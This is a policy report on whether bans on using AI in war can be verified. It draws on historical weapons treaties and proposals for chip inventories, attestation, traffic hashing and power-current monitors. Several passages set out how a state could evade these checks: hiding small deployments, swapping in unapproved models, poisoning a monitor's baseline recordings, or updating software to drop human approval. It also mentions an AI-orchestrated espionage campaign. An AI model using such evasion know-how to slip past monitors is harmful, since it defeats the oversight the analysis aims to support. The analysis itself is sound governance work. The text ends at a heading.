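As Japan weakened, American planners became more willing to use gas first. The army's Chemical Warfare Service estimated that large raids on Japan with toxic agents could cause five or ten million casualties. SIPRI reports that military and political leaders had become "less unwilling" to consider such raids as a final, decisive act, but by then they had nuclear weapons.

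### Why restraint failed for submarines

The London rules on submarine warfare also left the weapon legal, and the major powers that accepted them in 1930 and reaffirmed them in 1936 went on building submarines. The rules prohibited a submarine from sinking a merchant or passenger ship without first providing for the safety of the people on board. This was dangerous for the submarine's crew, because a submarine that surfaces to stop and search a ship gives up its main protection, which is being hidden underwater.

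The rules began to fail on the first day of war between Britain and Germany. On 3 September 1939 a German submarine torpedoed the liner *Athenia*, and 112 people died. The submarine's captain, Joseph Lemp, had orders to obey the rules, the evening was clear, and the *Athenia* was no threat to him. Britain treated the sinking as deliberate. By October Germany was attacking British merchant ships mostly without restriction, and Britain did the same to German ships from spring 1940. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

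Two incidents involving gas during the Second World War did not lead to escalation. In September 1939 retreating Polish troops used mustard gas mines to blow up a bridge at Jaslo, which injured 14 German soldiers, two of them fatally. Germany assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered the use of gas, and a German general stopped the foreign ministry from using the incident as propaganda. In December 1943 German bombs hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs at Bari, in Italy. The gas contaminated the harbour and drifted over the town. The Allies tried to hide the incident instead of using it as an excuse to escalate.

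Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, argues that similar accidents had such different results because armed forces have settled beliefs about the right way to fight, and they treat an accident as a reason to escalate only if it involves a kind of warfare they already favour. German submariners trained to attack merchant shipping, which made a mistake like Lemp's likely. The British navy thought submarines were for scouting and for attacking warships. When the British submarine *Salmon* met the German liner *Bremen* in December 1939, it surfaced and ordered the ship to stop, as the rules required, although the *Bremen* was carrying troops and would have been a lawful target.

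Neither army liked gas. It slowed movement, complicated supply and gave civilian chemists a say in operations, so officers had little wish to treat an accident as an attack. At Anzio, in Italy, a German shell hit an Allied store of chemical weapons and sent a cloud towards the German lines. The Allied commander told his German counterpart that it was an accident, and he was believed.

Legro tested his theory, which is based on military culture, against three rivals in seven situations involving submarines, bombing and gas. The rivals explain escalation by the confusion of battle, the fear of being attacked first, or a tendency to escalate common to all military organisations. By his own scoring, his theory predicted all seven outcomes and the general tendency to escalate predicted three. The other two theories were each right in two of the six cases for which he gave them a definite prediction.

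This evidence is less decisive than it looks, since all seven situations come from two countries in one war and Legro judged the predictions himself. The rules also differed in how much they restricted Germany. It could give up gas and still fight much as it wished, but obeying the submarine rules meant giving up the most effective way to cut off British trade. Britain depended far more on shipping than Germany did, so it could not deter those attacks by threatening the same. Legro's partial reply is that strategic circumstances do not explain every such preference. The British navy spent years preparing for war with Japan, an island country very vulnerable to attacks on its shipping, without seriously considering using submarines for those attacks.

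Both explanations could be right, and both suggest that limits on AI will be hard to maintain if armed forces find them inconvenient every day. An army that trains its officers to let a model choose targets because people are too slow will be prone to accidentally breaking its government's promise of human control.

### Blinding lasers and the weather

The blinding laser protocol is the best evidence that a ban on use can discourage development. States adopted it in October 1995 as an addition to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which diplomats now discuss autonomous weapons. Article 1 forbids states to use laser weapons "specifically designed" to "cause permanent blindness to unenhanced vision", even if blinding is only one of their combat functions. It also forbids transferring them to anyone. The protocol does not mention development, production or possession.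 Armies may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs or damage optical equipment, and incidental blindness from a legitimate use is not a breach.

The United States was developing a rifle-mounted laser called the Laser Countermeasure System, which could damage eyes as well as enemy sights. The Pentagon announced a policy against lasers designed to blind people permanently in September 1995 and cancelled the system the next month. In 1995, the Chinese company Norinco was also offering foreign buyers a portable laser, the ZM-87, and advertising that it could injure eyes. China joined the protocol in 1998. Norinco reportedly ended production in 2000, after making about 22.

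Two governments thus gave up weapons they could legally have kept. The ban on transfers removed the export market, so it may have mattered as much to Norinco as the ban on use. The Pentagon had little reason to buy a weapon that soldiers would not be allowed to fire as intended. The prospect of a ban and the campaign for it also seem to have worked before the treaty had legal force.

However, the armies gave up fairly little. They had other ways to stop an enemy soldier, and American forces had good reason to keep cheap blinding weapons from spreading. Both countries continued to develop dazzlers, lasers that impair vision only temporarily. A strong dazzler can injure eyes permanently at close range, so the knowledge needed for a blinding weapon still exists. The public record supports the claim that two known products disappeared, but it cannot rule out secret work because outsiders have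 no right to inspect military laser laboratories.

Blinding lasers also had a narrow purpose. An army that may not fire them at people loses most of its reason to buy them. Under a ban on some military uses of a general-purpose AI model, the developer could still sell it to office workers, programmers and scientists. A ban like the protocol would therefore do more to discourage the development of specialised military software than of the large models underlying it.

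The Environmental Modification Convention of 1977 adds very little evidence on this question. It followed an American operation in the Vietnam War that seeded clouds to lengthen the rainy season over enemy supply routes. The treaty bans hostile use of techniques that alter natural processes if the effects are "widespread, long-lasting or severe". It allows research and peaceful work, and some states run large rainmaking programmes. No party has formally accused another of a breach. But nobody has shown that such techniques would be very useful in war, so it is hard to credit the treaty with restraining anyone.

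### From banning use to banning possession

Two later treaties also banned development. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 does the same for chemical weapons and also bans their use. Zanders points out that both contain the phrase "never under any circumstances", so a state remains bound even if its enemy cheats. Most parties to the Geneva Protocol have since withdrawn their reservations, which had depended on a right to keep weapons for retaliation.

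Governments banned the development of biological weapons first because they expected to lose little. The United States had renounced them in 1969, when it already had nuclear weapons and doubted that biological weapons would be reliable in battle. A similar ban on chemical weapons took two more decades. Iraq, a party to the Geneva Protocol, used gas repeatedly against Iran in the 1980s, and Iran could do little in return. In 1988 Iraq also gassed Kurdish civilians in the Iraqi town of Halabja, and the Protocol does not cover internal conflicts. The attacks showed again that the ban on use protected weak opponents poorly, and more countries were acquiring the weapons. As the Cold War ended, Washington and Moscow also became willing to accept inspectors.

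The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union violated it from the start. Soon after signing, the Soviet leadership set up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes that secretly worked on germ weapons. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Its scientists could say that much of their equipment was for vaccine research, just as an AI laboratory can say that most of its chips are for commercial use.

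In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. Western governments did not learn how large the programme was until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain. President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. American and British experts visited some of the civilian sites in the early 1990s, but Russia never let them into its main military sites.

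An unverified ban on possession therefore did no better at stopping secret development than the ban on use had done in Germany. But it made development illegal, so what Pasechnik revealed proved that the Soviet Union was breaking a treaty. Britain and the United States used the information to demand explanations and visits, with some success. Germany's development of tabun was lawful under the Geneva Protocol, so even full knowledge of it would not have given the Allies proof of a violation.

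The chemical treaty has a permanent body of inspectors, and by July 2023 states had destroyed all the stocks they declared, more than 70,000 tons. But international investigators concluded that the Syrian air force used sarin in 2017, more than three years after Syria had joined the treaty and supposedly given up its weapons. Inspectors can supervise the destruction of declared stocks much more easily than they can find hidden ones.

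### What so few cases can support

| Rule | Use afterwards | Development afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol (1925) | Rare against states that could retaliate; repeated against weaker ones | Continued, often in secret |
| London submarine rules (1930, 1936) | Restraint collapsed early in the Second World War | Continued; the rules did not address it |
| Environmental Modification Convention (1977) | No party has formally alleged a breach | Civilian work continued; little known about military work |
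| Blinding laser protocol (1995) | No confirmed battlefield use by a party | Two known weapons abandoned; dazzlers continued |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972), without inspectors | No confirmed use in war by a party | Large secret Soviet programme |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993), with inspectors | Use by Syria after it joined | Declared stocks destroyed; some states hid weapons |

The first four rows are the bans on use, and two of them provide almost no evidence about whether such bans stop development. The submarine rules were not meant to affect development, and the environmental treaty concerns a weapon that may not work. In the other two cases, states kept developing gas weapons but stopped at least some development of blinding lasers. Two cases are too few to establish how bans on use generally affect development, and these two differ in too many ways to isolate the cause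 of the different outcomes.

Hidden programmes also make the record look better than it is. Historians know about tabun because Germany lost the war and Allied investigators could question its chemists, and about Biopreparat largely because insiders talked. A programme that stayed secret would not appear in the table, so the two that were discovered are a minimum.

None of the four bans on use is known to have ended the development of a weapon that armed forces already valued highly. Germany refrained from using a highly effective weapon, but it kept making that weapon until it was close to defeat.

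## What can inspectors check about AI in service?

Inspectors with access to a data centre could count its chips today, and within a few years they may be able to confirm which model the chips are running. They will find it much harder to establish what the model is for, or to show that nobody is running another copy elsewhere. Rules about which models a state may deploy are therefore easier to verify than promises that a human will approve every attack.

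In July 2025, Baker and colleagues proposed six largely independent layers of verification, based on published research and 18 expert interviews. The three technical layers are security features inside AI chips, devices that tap the network cables between chips, and sensors that measure signals such as power use. The three human layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think each layer could verify compliance on its own if states built it fully, and that a state that defeated one would still face the others. The human layers need little preparation, but states could probably evade the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress.

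The analysis covers activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. Training a leading model and serving it to the public both take that much computing, but a secret deployment may need far less.

In the same month, Harack, Trager and colleagues rated several kinds of agreement in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They concluded that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. A crash programme for a few important data centres might take about a year, and a wider system one to three years. They expected only limited verification of AI in weapons even after five years, largely because armed forces will not want to show their weapons to a rival. They also considered deployment harder to verify than development, because a model in service can run in many places for many purposes, and the records of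 its work contain its users' secrets.

### Counting chips and visiting data centres

To start an inventory, each government declares its data centres and the chips in them, and inspectors compare the declaration with manufacturers' production and sales records. They then visit the sites, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. Scher and Thiergart note that states could start such visits immediately, because the visits require permission but no new technology.

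Public records already reveal who owns most advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace all but roughly a million. The chips' locations are less well known. Epoch had identified the buildings that house 15 per cent of the chips, although it had looked only for large sites.

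An inventory limits how much computing a state can do on its declared chips, but it doesn't show what the chips are used for. It also reveals their locations to rivals, whose armed forces may regard it as a list of targets. Chips could instead report a rough location by exchanging signed messages with servers around the world, since the response times limit how far a chip can be from each server. The chips would need better protection than current ones have, because anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could make it appear to be somewhere else.

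### Confirming which model is running

Suppose a treaty requires approval before deployment, and the parties have approved a model. Their evaluators compute a hash of its weights, a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered a single number in the file. Attestation, which is signed evidence of what a computer is running, could then work as follows:

1. The operator loads the model, and a protected part of the chip computes the hash again.
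2. The chip signs the hash with a secret key that no other chip has.
3. The inspector checks the signature and compares the hash with the approved one.

The inspector learns that the approved model is on that chip, but nothing about its weights. Harack and colleagues suggest that the operator also declare an "inference plan", which could list the permitted users and limit the topics and the computation per request. This would partly prevent the use of extra inference to exceed a capability ceiling.

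Some leading chips already offer a basic version of this check through a feature called confidential computing. Scher and Thiergart warn that a well-funded government might be able to defeat the security of existing chips, extract a key and sign false reports. Both sides must also trust the chip's manufacturer, because inspectors cannot examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. New security features would take several years to design and spread to a meaningful share of all chips.

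Attestation also covers only the chips that take part. An operator can show a valid signature from one rack while running an unapproved model in another building. To rule that out, inspectors need a complete inventory of chips and an account of the work each one did.

### Checking logged work without reading it

An inspector who knows which model is running still doesn't know what people ask it to do. The operator's log of requests and answers would show this, but no intelligence agency would hand its log to a rival. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device that would let the operator keep the log secret but not rewrite it afterwards. It would sit on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. Together with a neutral data centre, which Harack and colleagues propose, it would allow this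 check:

1. The device computes a hash of every message that enters or leaves, and sends the inspector only the hashes.
2. The operator stores the messages.
3. Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes at random and asks for the matching messages.
4. The operator sends these to the neutral data centre, which both sides have helped to build and from which neither can extract the other's data.
5. Software there confirms that the messages match their hashes, runs the model again to see whether it gives the recorded answers, and tests the messages against the treaty's rules.
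6. The inspector learns only whether they passed.

Neither side has to trust a processor the other made. Optical splitters, which divide a beam of light in two, let the operator see everything sent to the inspector and confirm that it contains only hashes.

Random sampling works well against habitual cheating. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the inspector checks *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

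1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Cankaya and colleagues give the example of an operator who falsifies one record in a thousand. An inspector who checks 3,200 records has a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one false one, however many records there are in total. But sampling works poorly against rare violations. If a single forbidden order is hidden among a billion honest records, 3,200 checks have about a three in a million chance of finding it. A ban on autonomous attacks is meant to prevent such rare events, so inspectors would need software that screens nearly all the records, which takes much more computing.

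The design makes it hard to send the results of undeclared work out through the cables, but it doesn't detect the work itself. Guards or cameras are also needed to make sure that nobody carries the results out on a disk or installs a hidden transmitter. Re-running the model is difficult too, because the same model can give slightly different answers to the same request. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) is about exact replay.

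The device is only a specification so far, but Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. The neutral data centre is a much bigger project, and Harack and colleagues say it is not yet clear that anyone can make one secure enough.

### Measuring chips from outside

A log records only the work that went through it, so inspectors also want an independent sign of what the chips are doing. The newest test of this idea is *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026). Kimpson clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of electric current. Some recordings captured declared work, in which the chip either answered requests or sat idle. Kimpson fitted a statistical monitor to these recordings alone, so the monitor had no examples of forbidden work to learn from.

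Kimpson then ran training disguised in five ways. The monitor flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second stretches that contained training. In a continuous trial on a separate day, it detected all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among declared work, with a median delay of three seconds. It gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

At that false-alarm rate, inspectors monitoring 10,000 chips, each with its own sensor, would face more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. The trial was too short to measure the rate precisely. Inspectors could combine signals from many chips, but nobody has shown how well that works. Kimpson used a single chip and a very small model, with 168 million parameters.

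The recordings of declared work are also a weak point. If the operator runs forbidden work while inspectors are recording, the monitor can learn to accept that work and then miss violations with no outward sign of failure. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and regularly test the monitor with work it should flag.

Two other studies from 2026, which Kimpson summarises, instead trained software on examples of both permitted and forbidden work. They reported 97 and 98 per cent accuracy, but in one of them detection fell to 43 per cent when forbidden work was disguised in a way that the examples did not include.

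An alarm from Kimpson's monitor means only that the work differs from the declaration. It would prompt an investigation, as an anomaly does under nuclear safeguards, and the explanation may be innocent. The test has a bigger gap for an agreement on deployment, because all the hidden AI work in it was training. A state that breaks such an agreement would more likely run a forbidden model in place of an approved one. Kimpson did not test whether the current reveals a switch between two models that both answer requests.

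### Testing models and questioning people

Anyone can test a public model by sending it requests through its website or programming interface, and the owner reveals little that customers cannot already see. But Baker and colleagues point out that such tests miss every deployment that is not public, including one built for cyberattacks. A dishonest operator might also recognise the inspectors, perhaps by their network address, and give them different answers from those customers get. Even if the operator is honest, testers cannot learn from the answers how the owner made the model. If the model helps with a dangerous request, they cannot tell whether its safeguards were always weak or somebody trained them away.

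An inspector could test a non-public model inside protected hardware that hides the weights from the inspector and the test questions from the owner. Secrecy keeps the owner from preparing the model for the questions, but the owner would want assurance that they measure danger and do not extract military information. Harack and colleagues suggest that open tests, which both sides have examined, might help show what a secret test is doing. Evaluation is still immature, so even perfect security would not make the results reliable.

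Human sources can reveal why an organisation deployed a model, which no sensor can measure. An engineer may know that a system sold as a planning tool also selects targets, or that a second data centre exists. Governments could set up whistleblower programmes and interviews now, and their intelligence agencies already look for such sources. But an employee who can describe a violation can also reveal lawful military secrets, which is a risk for the inspected state. Baker and colleagues therefore favour private reporting channels with a narrow scope.

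How well these methods work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. Western governments learned the size of the Soviet germ weapons programme only when an insider defected. A small deployment of an existing AI model might need only a few trusted engineers, and staff in an authoritarian state would take a great risk by speaking to foreigners.

| Check | What goes in | What it can prove | What the inspector learns | State in late 2026 |
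|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Declarations, production and sales records | How many chips a state has declared, and who owns them | Size and location of its computing | Possible now; public records cover most chips |
| Site inspection | Visits, counts and cameras | That declared chips are present and stay there | Layout and security of the site | Possible now, with permission |
| Attestation | Signed hashes from chips | That an approved model is on a particular chip | A hash | Basic versions exist; may not withstand a determined state |
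| Checks of logged work | Hashes of all traffic, then random samples | That sampled records are true and follow the rules | Pass or fail | Design only |
| Power sensors | Electric current and recordings of declared work | That a chip's work resembles its declaration | When the chip is busy, and roughly with what | Laboratory tests |
| Tests of deployed models | Questions and tasks | What the model did in those tests | Some of its abilities | Possible now for public models |
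| Human sources | Testimony and intelligence | Potentially anything, including purpose | Potentially anything, including unrelated secrets | Possible now |

### How small could a forbidden deployment be?

The number of chips that a deployment needs depends on how much text its agents produce. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, so:

chips = agents × tokens per second per agent ÷ tokens per second per chip

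Suppose a state wants 30,000 agents to search for flaws in a rival's computer networks. If each agent produces 50 tokens a second and each chip can produce 1,000, the state needs:

30,000 × 50 ÷ 1,000 = 1,500 chips

Both rates are assumptions, and the real ones depend on the model, the chip and the task. The same agents would need 7,500 chips at 200 tokens a second per chip, or 300 chips at 5,000 tokens a second per chip. The model's weights must also fit into the chips' combined memory, so a large model needs a minimum number of chips even to run a single agent.

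If the state put 1,500 chips comparable to Nvidia's H100 in a building of their own, they would use about 1.5 megawatts, far below the 10 megawatts at which satellite detection becomes reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a site with 10,000 such chips needs large cooling plants that look odd on a building of its size, while one with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket. Software that one researcher trained to find data centres in satellite images missed all four in the sample that were below 10 megawatts. Inspectors could not pick out the building from electricity records either, because thousands of ordinary data centres may use as much power.

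Chip records might eventually work better, but they don't yet. If about a million chips remain unaccounted for, they would be enough for more than 600 clusters of this size.

The state could also hide the agents in a data centre that inspectors already know about. 1,500 chips would be only 1.5 per cent of a site with 100,000. Baker and colleagues doubt that power sensors could catch a small deployment, because it could fall within the sensors' margin of error. They think chip features and network taps might catch it, since these could account for every use of a model. Individual sensors like Kimpson's would narrow the margin, but only if inspectors can tell from the current which model is running.

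If the agents finished their search in a week, they would use less than a tenth of the computing that 2,000 chips do in two months. The example therefore lies at or below the bottom of the range that Baker and colleagues set out to verify. Their proposals are much better suited to a ban on mass deployment, where millions of people or a whole army use a forbidden model every day. They also better suit a proposal by Scher and Thiergart to keep the weights inside one closely watched data centre, although that works only if inspectors know the model exists.

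### Why purpose is harder to check than quantity

An inspector can count chips without knowing what anyone intends to do with them, but checking the purpose of an AI's use often requires facts from outside the data centre. Harack and colleagues give the example of a model that looks for weaknesses in software. A security company might use it to repair them, while a criminal might use it to exploit them. The request and the answer could be identical in both cases, so an inspector could not tell them apart even with a complete and accurate log. The inspector would also have to know who received the answer and what they did next.

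A promise of human control is difficult to verify for a similar reason. An air-defence system might display each target and wait for an officer to press a button. A small software change could make it treat every target as approved after two seconds. The model, chips and cables would stay the same, and an inspector who measured power use would probably see no difference.

Attestation could cover the approval software as well as the model. The chips would sign a hash of the whole program, and the inspector would confirm that the program waits for the button. But the state could install a different version after the inspection. Harack and colleagues call this the software update problem, and it's especially hard to solve for armed forces, which update their software often. If the chips had to send signed reports continuously, the other parties would at least notice when the reports stopped.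 That could give them some warning, unless the state stopped the reports only when it launched its attack.

Even if inspectors verify the software, they can confirm only that somebody pressed the button to approve a target. Timing records might show, for example, that one officer approved 300 targets in ten minutes, but that would help inspectors only if the treaty defined what counts as a decision.

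An inspected state can show a rival a command post where officers approve every strike, but it cannot easily prove that it has no other command post where they don't. Inspectors deal with such claims by accounting for a limited resource, such as chips. A chip shown to be doing permitted work has less capacity for anything else. This accounting limits how much computing power a state could be using elsewhere, but it doesn't rule out forbidden uses of a permitted system, since a lawful planning tool can produce a forbidden attack plan as part of the same day's work.

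### What a state reveals by proving that it complies

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman describe a trade-off that can prevent arms control even when both sides would benefit from it. An agreement needs enough transparency to expose cheating, but that transparency can make a state that complies less secure. Harack and colleagues give the example of a nuclear base, where inspections may show a rival how to attack it. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security services against him.

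Harack and colleagues say the severity of the trade-off depends on how sensitive the information is, how much a check exposes beyond what the treaty requires, and how much the rival's spies already know. Counting the chips in a commercial data centre that satellites can see reveals little that would harm a state, but reading the requests that an air force sends to its planning model could reveal enough to make the state lose a war. A military AI system may contain many secrets, unlike a station in Antarctica.

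Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, use two variables to explain why some technologies with both civilian and military uses are harder to control than others. The first is how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian use. Inspectors need more access when the two look alike. The second is how closely the technology is integrated with the civilian economy and with other military activities. The more integrated it is, the more secrets that access exposes.

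Tanks do well on both variables because they look like weapons and companies have no other use for them. General-purpose AI does badly on both because the same model, running on the same chips, can serve a bank and a military cyber unit on the same day.

Drafters can make an agreement easier to check by choosing what to restrict. A connection between a model and a nuclear launch network has no civilian purpose, so an inspector who found one would have little doubt about what it was for. However, the inspector would have to examine one of the state's most secret networks. Inspectors checking a ban on cyberattacks by AI agents would not need access to the launch network, but they would have to distinguish attacking agents from the many that companies use to test their own defences.

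Governments could also keep military AI out of commercial data centres, so that inspectors could enter them without learning military secrets. That would still leave the problem of inspecting military sites. Harack and colleagues suggest housing military chips in sealed containers, which inspectors would examine before the state moved them to a secret location. Monitoring equipment inside the containers would continue to report on the chips' work without revealing their location.

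The more ambitious hope is that hashes and a neutral data centre will remove most of the trade-off, because the inspector would see only a pass or fail. This seems plausible for rules that software can apply, such as a list of approved models. It seems less plausible for a rule about human judgement, because the software would need the context of a military operation and somebody would have to check its result. The progress published since July 2025, a gateway design and laboratory tests on individual chips, is useful but far short of the crash programme that Harack and colleagues had in mind.

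### AI inside weapons

A drone or missile is harder to inspect than a data centre because it moves, an enemy may capture it, and details of its design can help a rival defeat it. States use their own procedures to review whether their weapons comply with the rules as they interpret them, and outsiders see very little of these reviews.

Harack and colleagues consider several ways a state could offer more proof. It could let a neutral expert examine the hardware and confirm that the onboard AI cannot fire the weapon. But another computer could send the firing signal by radio, so this would limit autonomy only where the weapon may lose contact. The state could also show that the weapon has too little computing power or memory to operate alone. Both methods reveal the design, and engineers could change the hardware afterwards.

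Alternatively, the state could prove that the weapon contains an approved model. Technicians would load the model at a jointly monitored site, and the weapon's chip would encrypt it so nobody could copy it from the wreckage. Inspectors could later check the model's hash. No such system is known to exist, and Harack and colleagues guess that developing one would take several years of focused work, if it is possible at all.

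The remaining option is to check how the armed forces used the weapon. The weapon would record its sensor data and commands, and the state would give its rivals hashes of these records at the time. After the war, a neutral body could examine the originals and decide whether a human had approved each attack. Waiting until then protects current operations, and the prospect of inspection might still deter some violations. But a government that suspects its enemy of cheating during the war would have to decide whether to keep its own promise without any inspection results.

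## What could a state gain from a secret model without deploying it openly?

A state could use a secret model to find flaws in a rival's software, design weapons, read intercepted messages and build better models, without connecting it to a weapon or offering it to the public. Agreements that don't restrict training tend to rest on the assumption that a model brings an advantage only once its owner deploys it, and that others will then notice.

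Much of what a model produces is text, such as a list of software flaws, a design or a briefing. A few dozen people can use these without any visible change in how the state operates. Some uses do require deployment, since an army, for example, can't fight with a model it has never installed.

### Five ways to exploit a secret model

The table lists kinds of exploitation from most to least visible. It applies to a model that is above any agreed ceiling and has no approval, and it leaves out treaties on particular weapons.

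| Exploitation | What outsiders could see | Ban on attacks without a human decision | Ban on connection to listed systems | Ceiling or prior approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battlefield systems | Equipment, exercises and combat, but not which model is running | Covers major attacks | Covers listed systems | Covers it |
| Cyber operations | Some intrusions, often late | Covers some attacks, but not the search for flaws | Does not cover it | Covers regular use |
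| Weapons design | Tests and production, perhaps years later | Does not cover it | Does not cover it | Covers regular use |
| Intelligence and planning | Almost nothing | Does not cover it | Covers it only if the model feeds a listed system | Covers regular use |
| AI research | Computing that looks like lawful training | Does not cover it | Does not cover it | Unclear, because it may count as research |

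An army could train its drone crews with a permitted model and swap in the secret one just before a war. Rivals could watch it fit computers to a thousand drones and train the crews, and they could see how well the drones performed in combat, but they would still see no violation.

Cyber operations start more quietly because the attacker can search for flaws in its own copies of the software, without touching the target's network. Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview, which its staff could use for six weeks before the restricted release, found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems, browsers and open-source projects. A government with such a model could keep the flaws secret and still use them after deleting the model.

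Breaking into the target is riskier because the victim may notice, but the evidence may not show what software the attacker used. Anthropic says it disrupted the first reported AI-orchestrated espionage campaign in late 2025, which it could do because the attackers were using its model. A government that ran a model on its own chips would have no outside company watching its requests. A ban on attacks without human approval would not help much, because an officer could approve each intrusion. The rival's best protection may be a comparable model, which could find many of the same flaws in time to repair them.

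A weapons laboratory might use a secret model to design a better heat shield for a warhead. Outsiders would see nothing until the flight tests, which wouldn't reveal that AI had helped. However, the model would speed up design but not testing or production. If design takes three years of a nine-year programme, making it three times as fast would save two years.

Intelligence work can stay hidden even while it changes the course of a war. Britain read much of Germany's coded radio traffic during the Second World War, and German investigators kept finding other explanations for British successes. A model that sorts intercepted messages or predicts how a rival will negotiate could run on a few chips and be used by a few officials, so rivals would see only that the state was making good decisions.

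AI research is in the last row because a data centre full of it is lawful and expected under an agreement that leaves training free. The research produces another model, which the state can also hide. It would be reasonable to swap the last two rows, since AI research needs far more computing than intelligence work.

### What AI companies gain from internal use

Governments publish little about their own models, so the best evidence on internal deployment comes from companies. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the figure uses a scale from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human in the loop. "Leads" means AL4, where Claude completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person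 supervises. None of the measured work reached AL5. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

These figures show how widely a company can use AI internally, but not how much of the work depended on unreleased models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a clearer example. It describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. While only OpenAI had access to it, the model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. In an internal test, it also found a better way to train a small language model. OpenAI therefore gained new knowledge from the model without offering it to customers.

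All these figures are self-reported, and companies have mixed motives. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that its AI is helping to build the next version. But the company has promised stronger security once AI doubles the speed of its research, which gives it a reason to find that this hasn't happened. METR, an independent non-profit that assesses AI risk, has criticised some of Anthropic's earlier evidence. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites METR's research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from staff surveys.

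Research also doesn't become a quarter faster when agents lead a quarter of the work, because people still have to direct and check them. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, an Anthropic study found that agents spend about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

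At OpenAI, agents' estimated success rate when working on their own on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that success ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models.

### Does AI speed up AI research?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help, and says the company has not reached that point. In August 2026, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had sped up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 also reported no sustained doubling of research speed attributable to AI.

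An economic model published the same month reached a similarly cautious conclusion about whether the process could feed itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers and chips. In simplified form, their condition is:

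return to research × research gain per point of capability × capability gain from better algorithms > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because research inputs and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. They set the capability gain at 6.5, because a model gains about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests, when algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient. The acceleration therefore sustains itself only if each extra point makes research more productive by at least:

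1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 15 per cent

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9 per cent. They start from a survey in which Anthropic engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and spread this over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8:

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

On these numbers, a 10 per cent improvement in algorithms leads to a further improvement of about 6 per cent, then about 3 per cent, and so on until the effect disappears. The fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, which would make the feedback even weaker. But Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point has been rising, and they have almost no direct evidence of its size.

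In November, after studying Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, METR estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause and attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. The evidence included test scores for three internal models that were better than any the public had seen.

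METR's estimate is in tension with the system card, but the gap may be small. If AI caused 80 per cent of a doubling, AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast, slightly less than double. METR also had data from October, after Anthropic published the card.

The public can't check METR's reasoning very well. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying the evidence could help other developers. METR also warned that its measure may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. It added that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

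Even a confirmed doubling would not show whether the acceleration can sustain itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that progress can be rapid without amplifying itself, and that self-amplification can begin before anyone sees an acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Cunningham and colleagues list several that could appear, including a shortage of computing power for experiments.

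METR's evidence is newer and more direct than the economic estimate, so AI probably speeds up research at Anthropic substantially. It's much less clear that AI would do the same in a laboratory that could not keep adding chips and people.

### What a hidden laboratory would get

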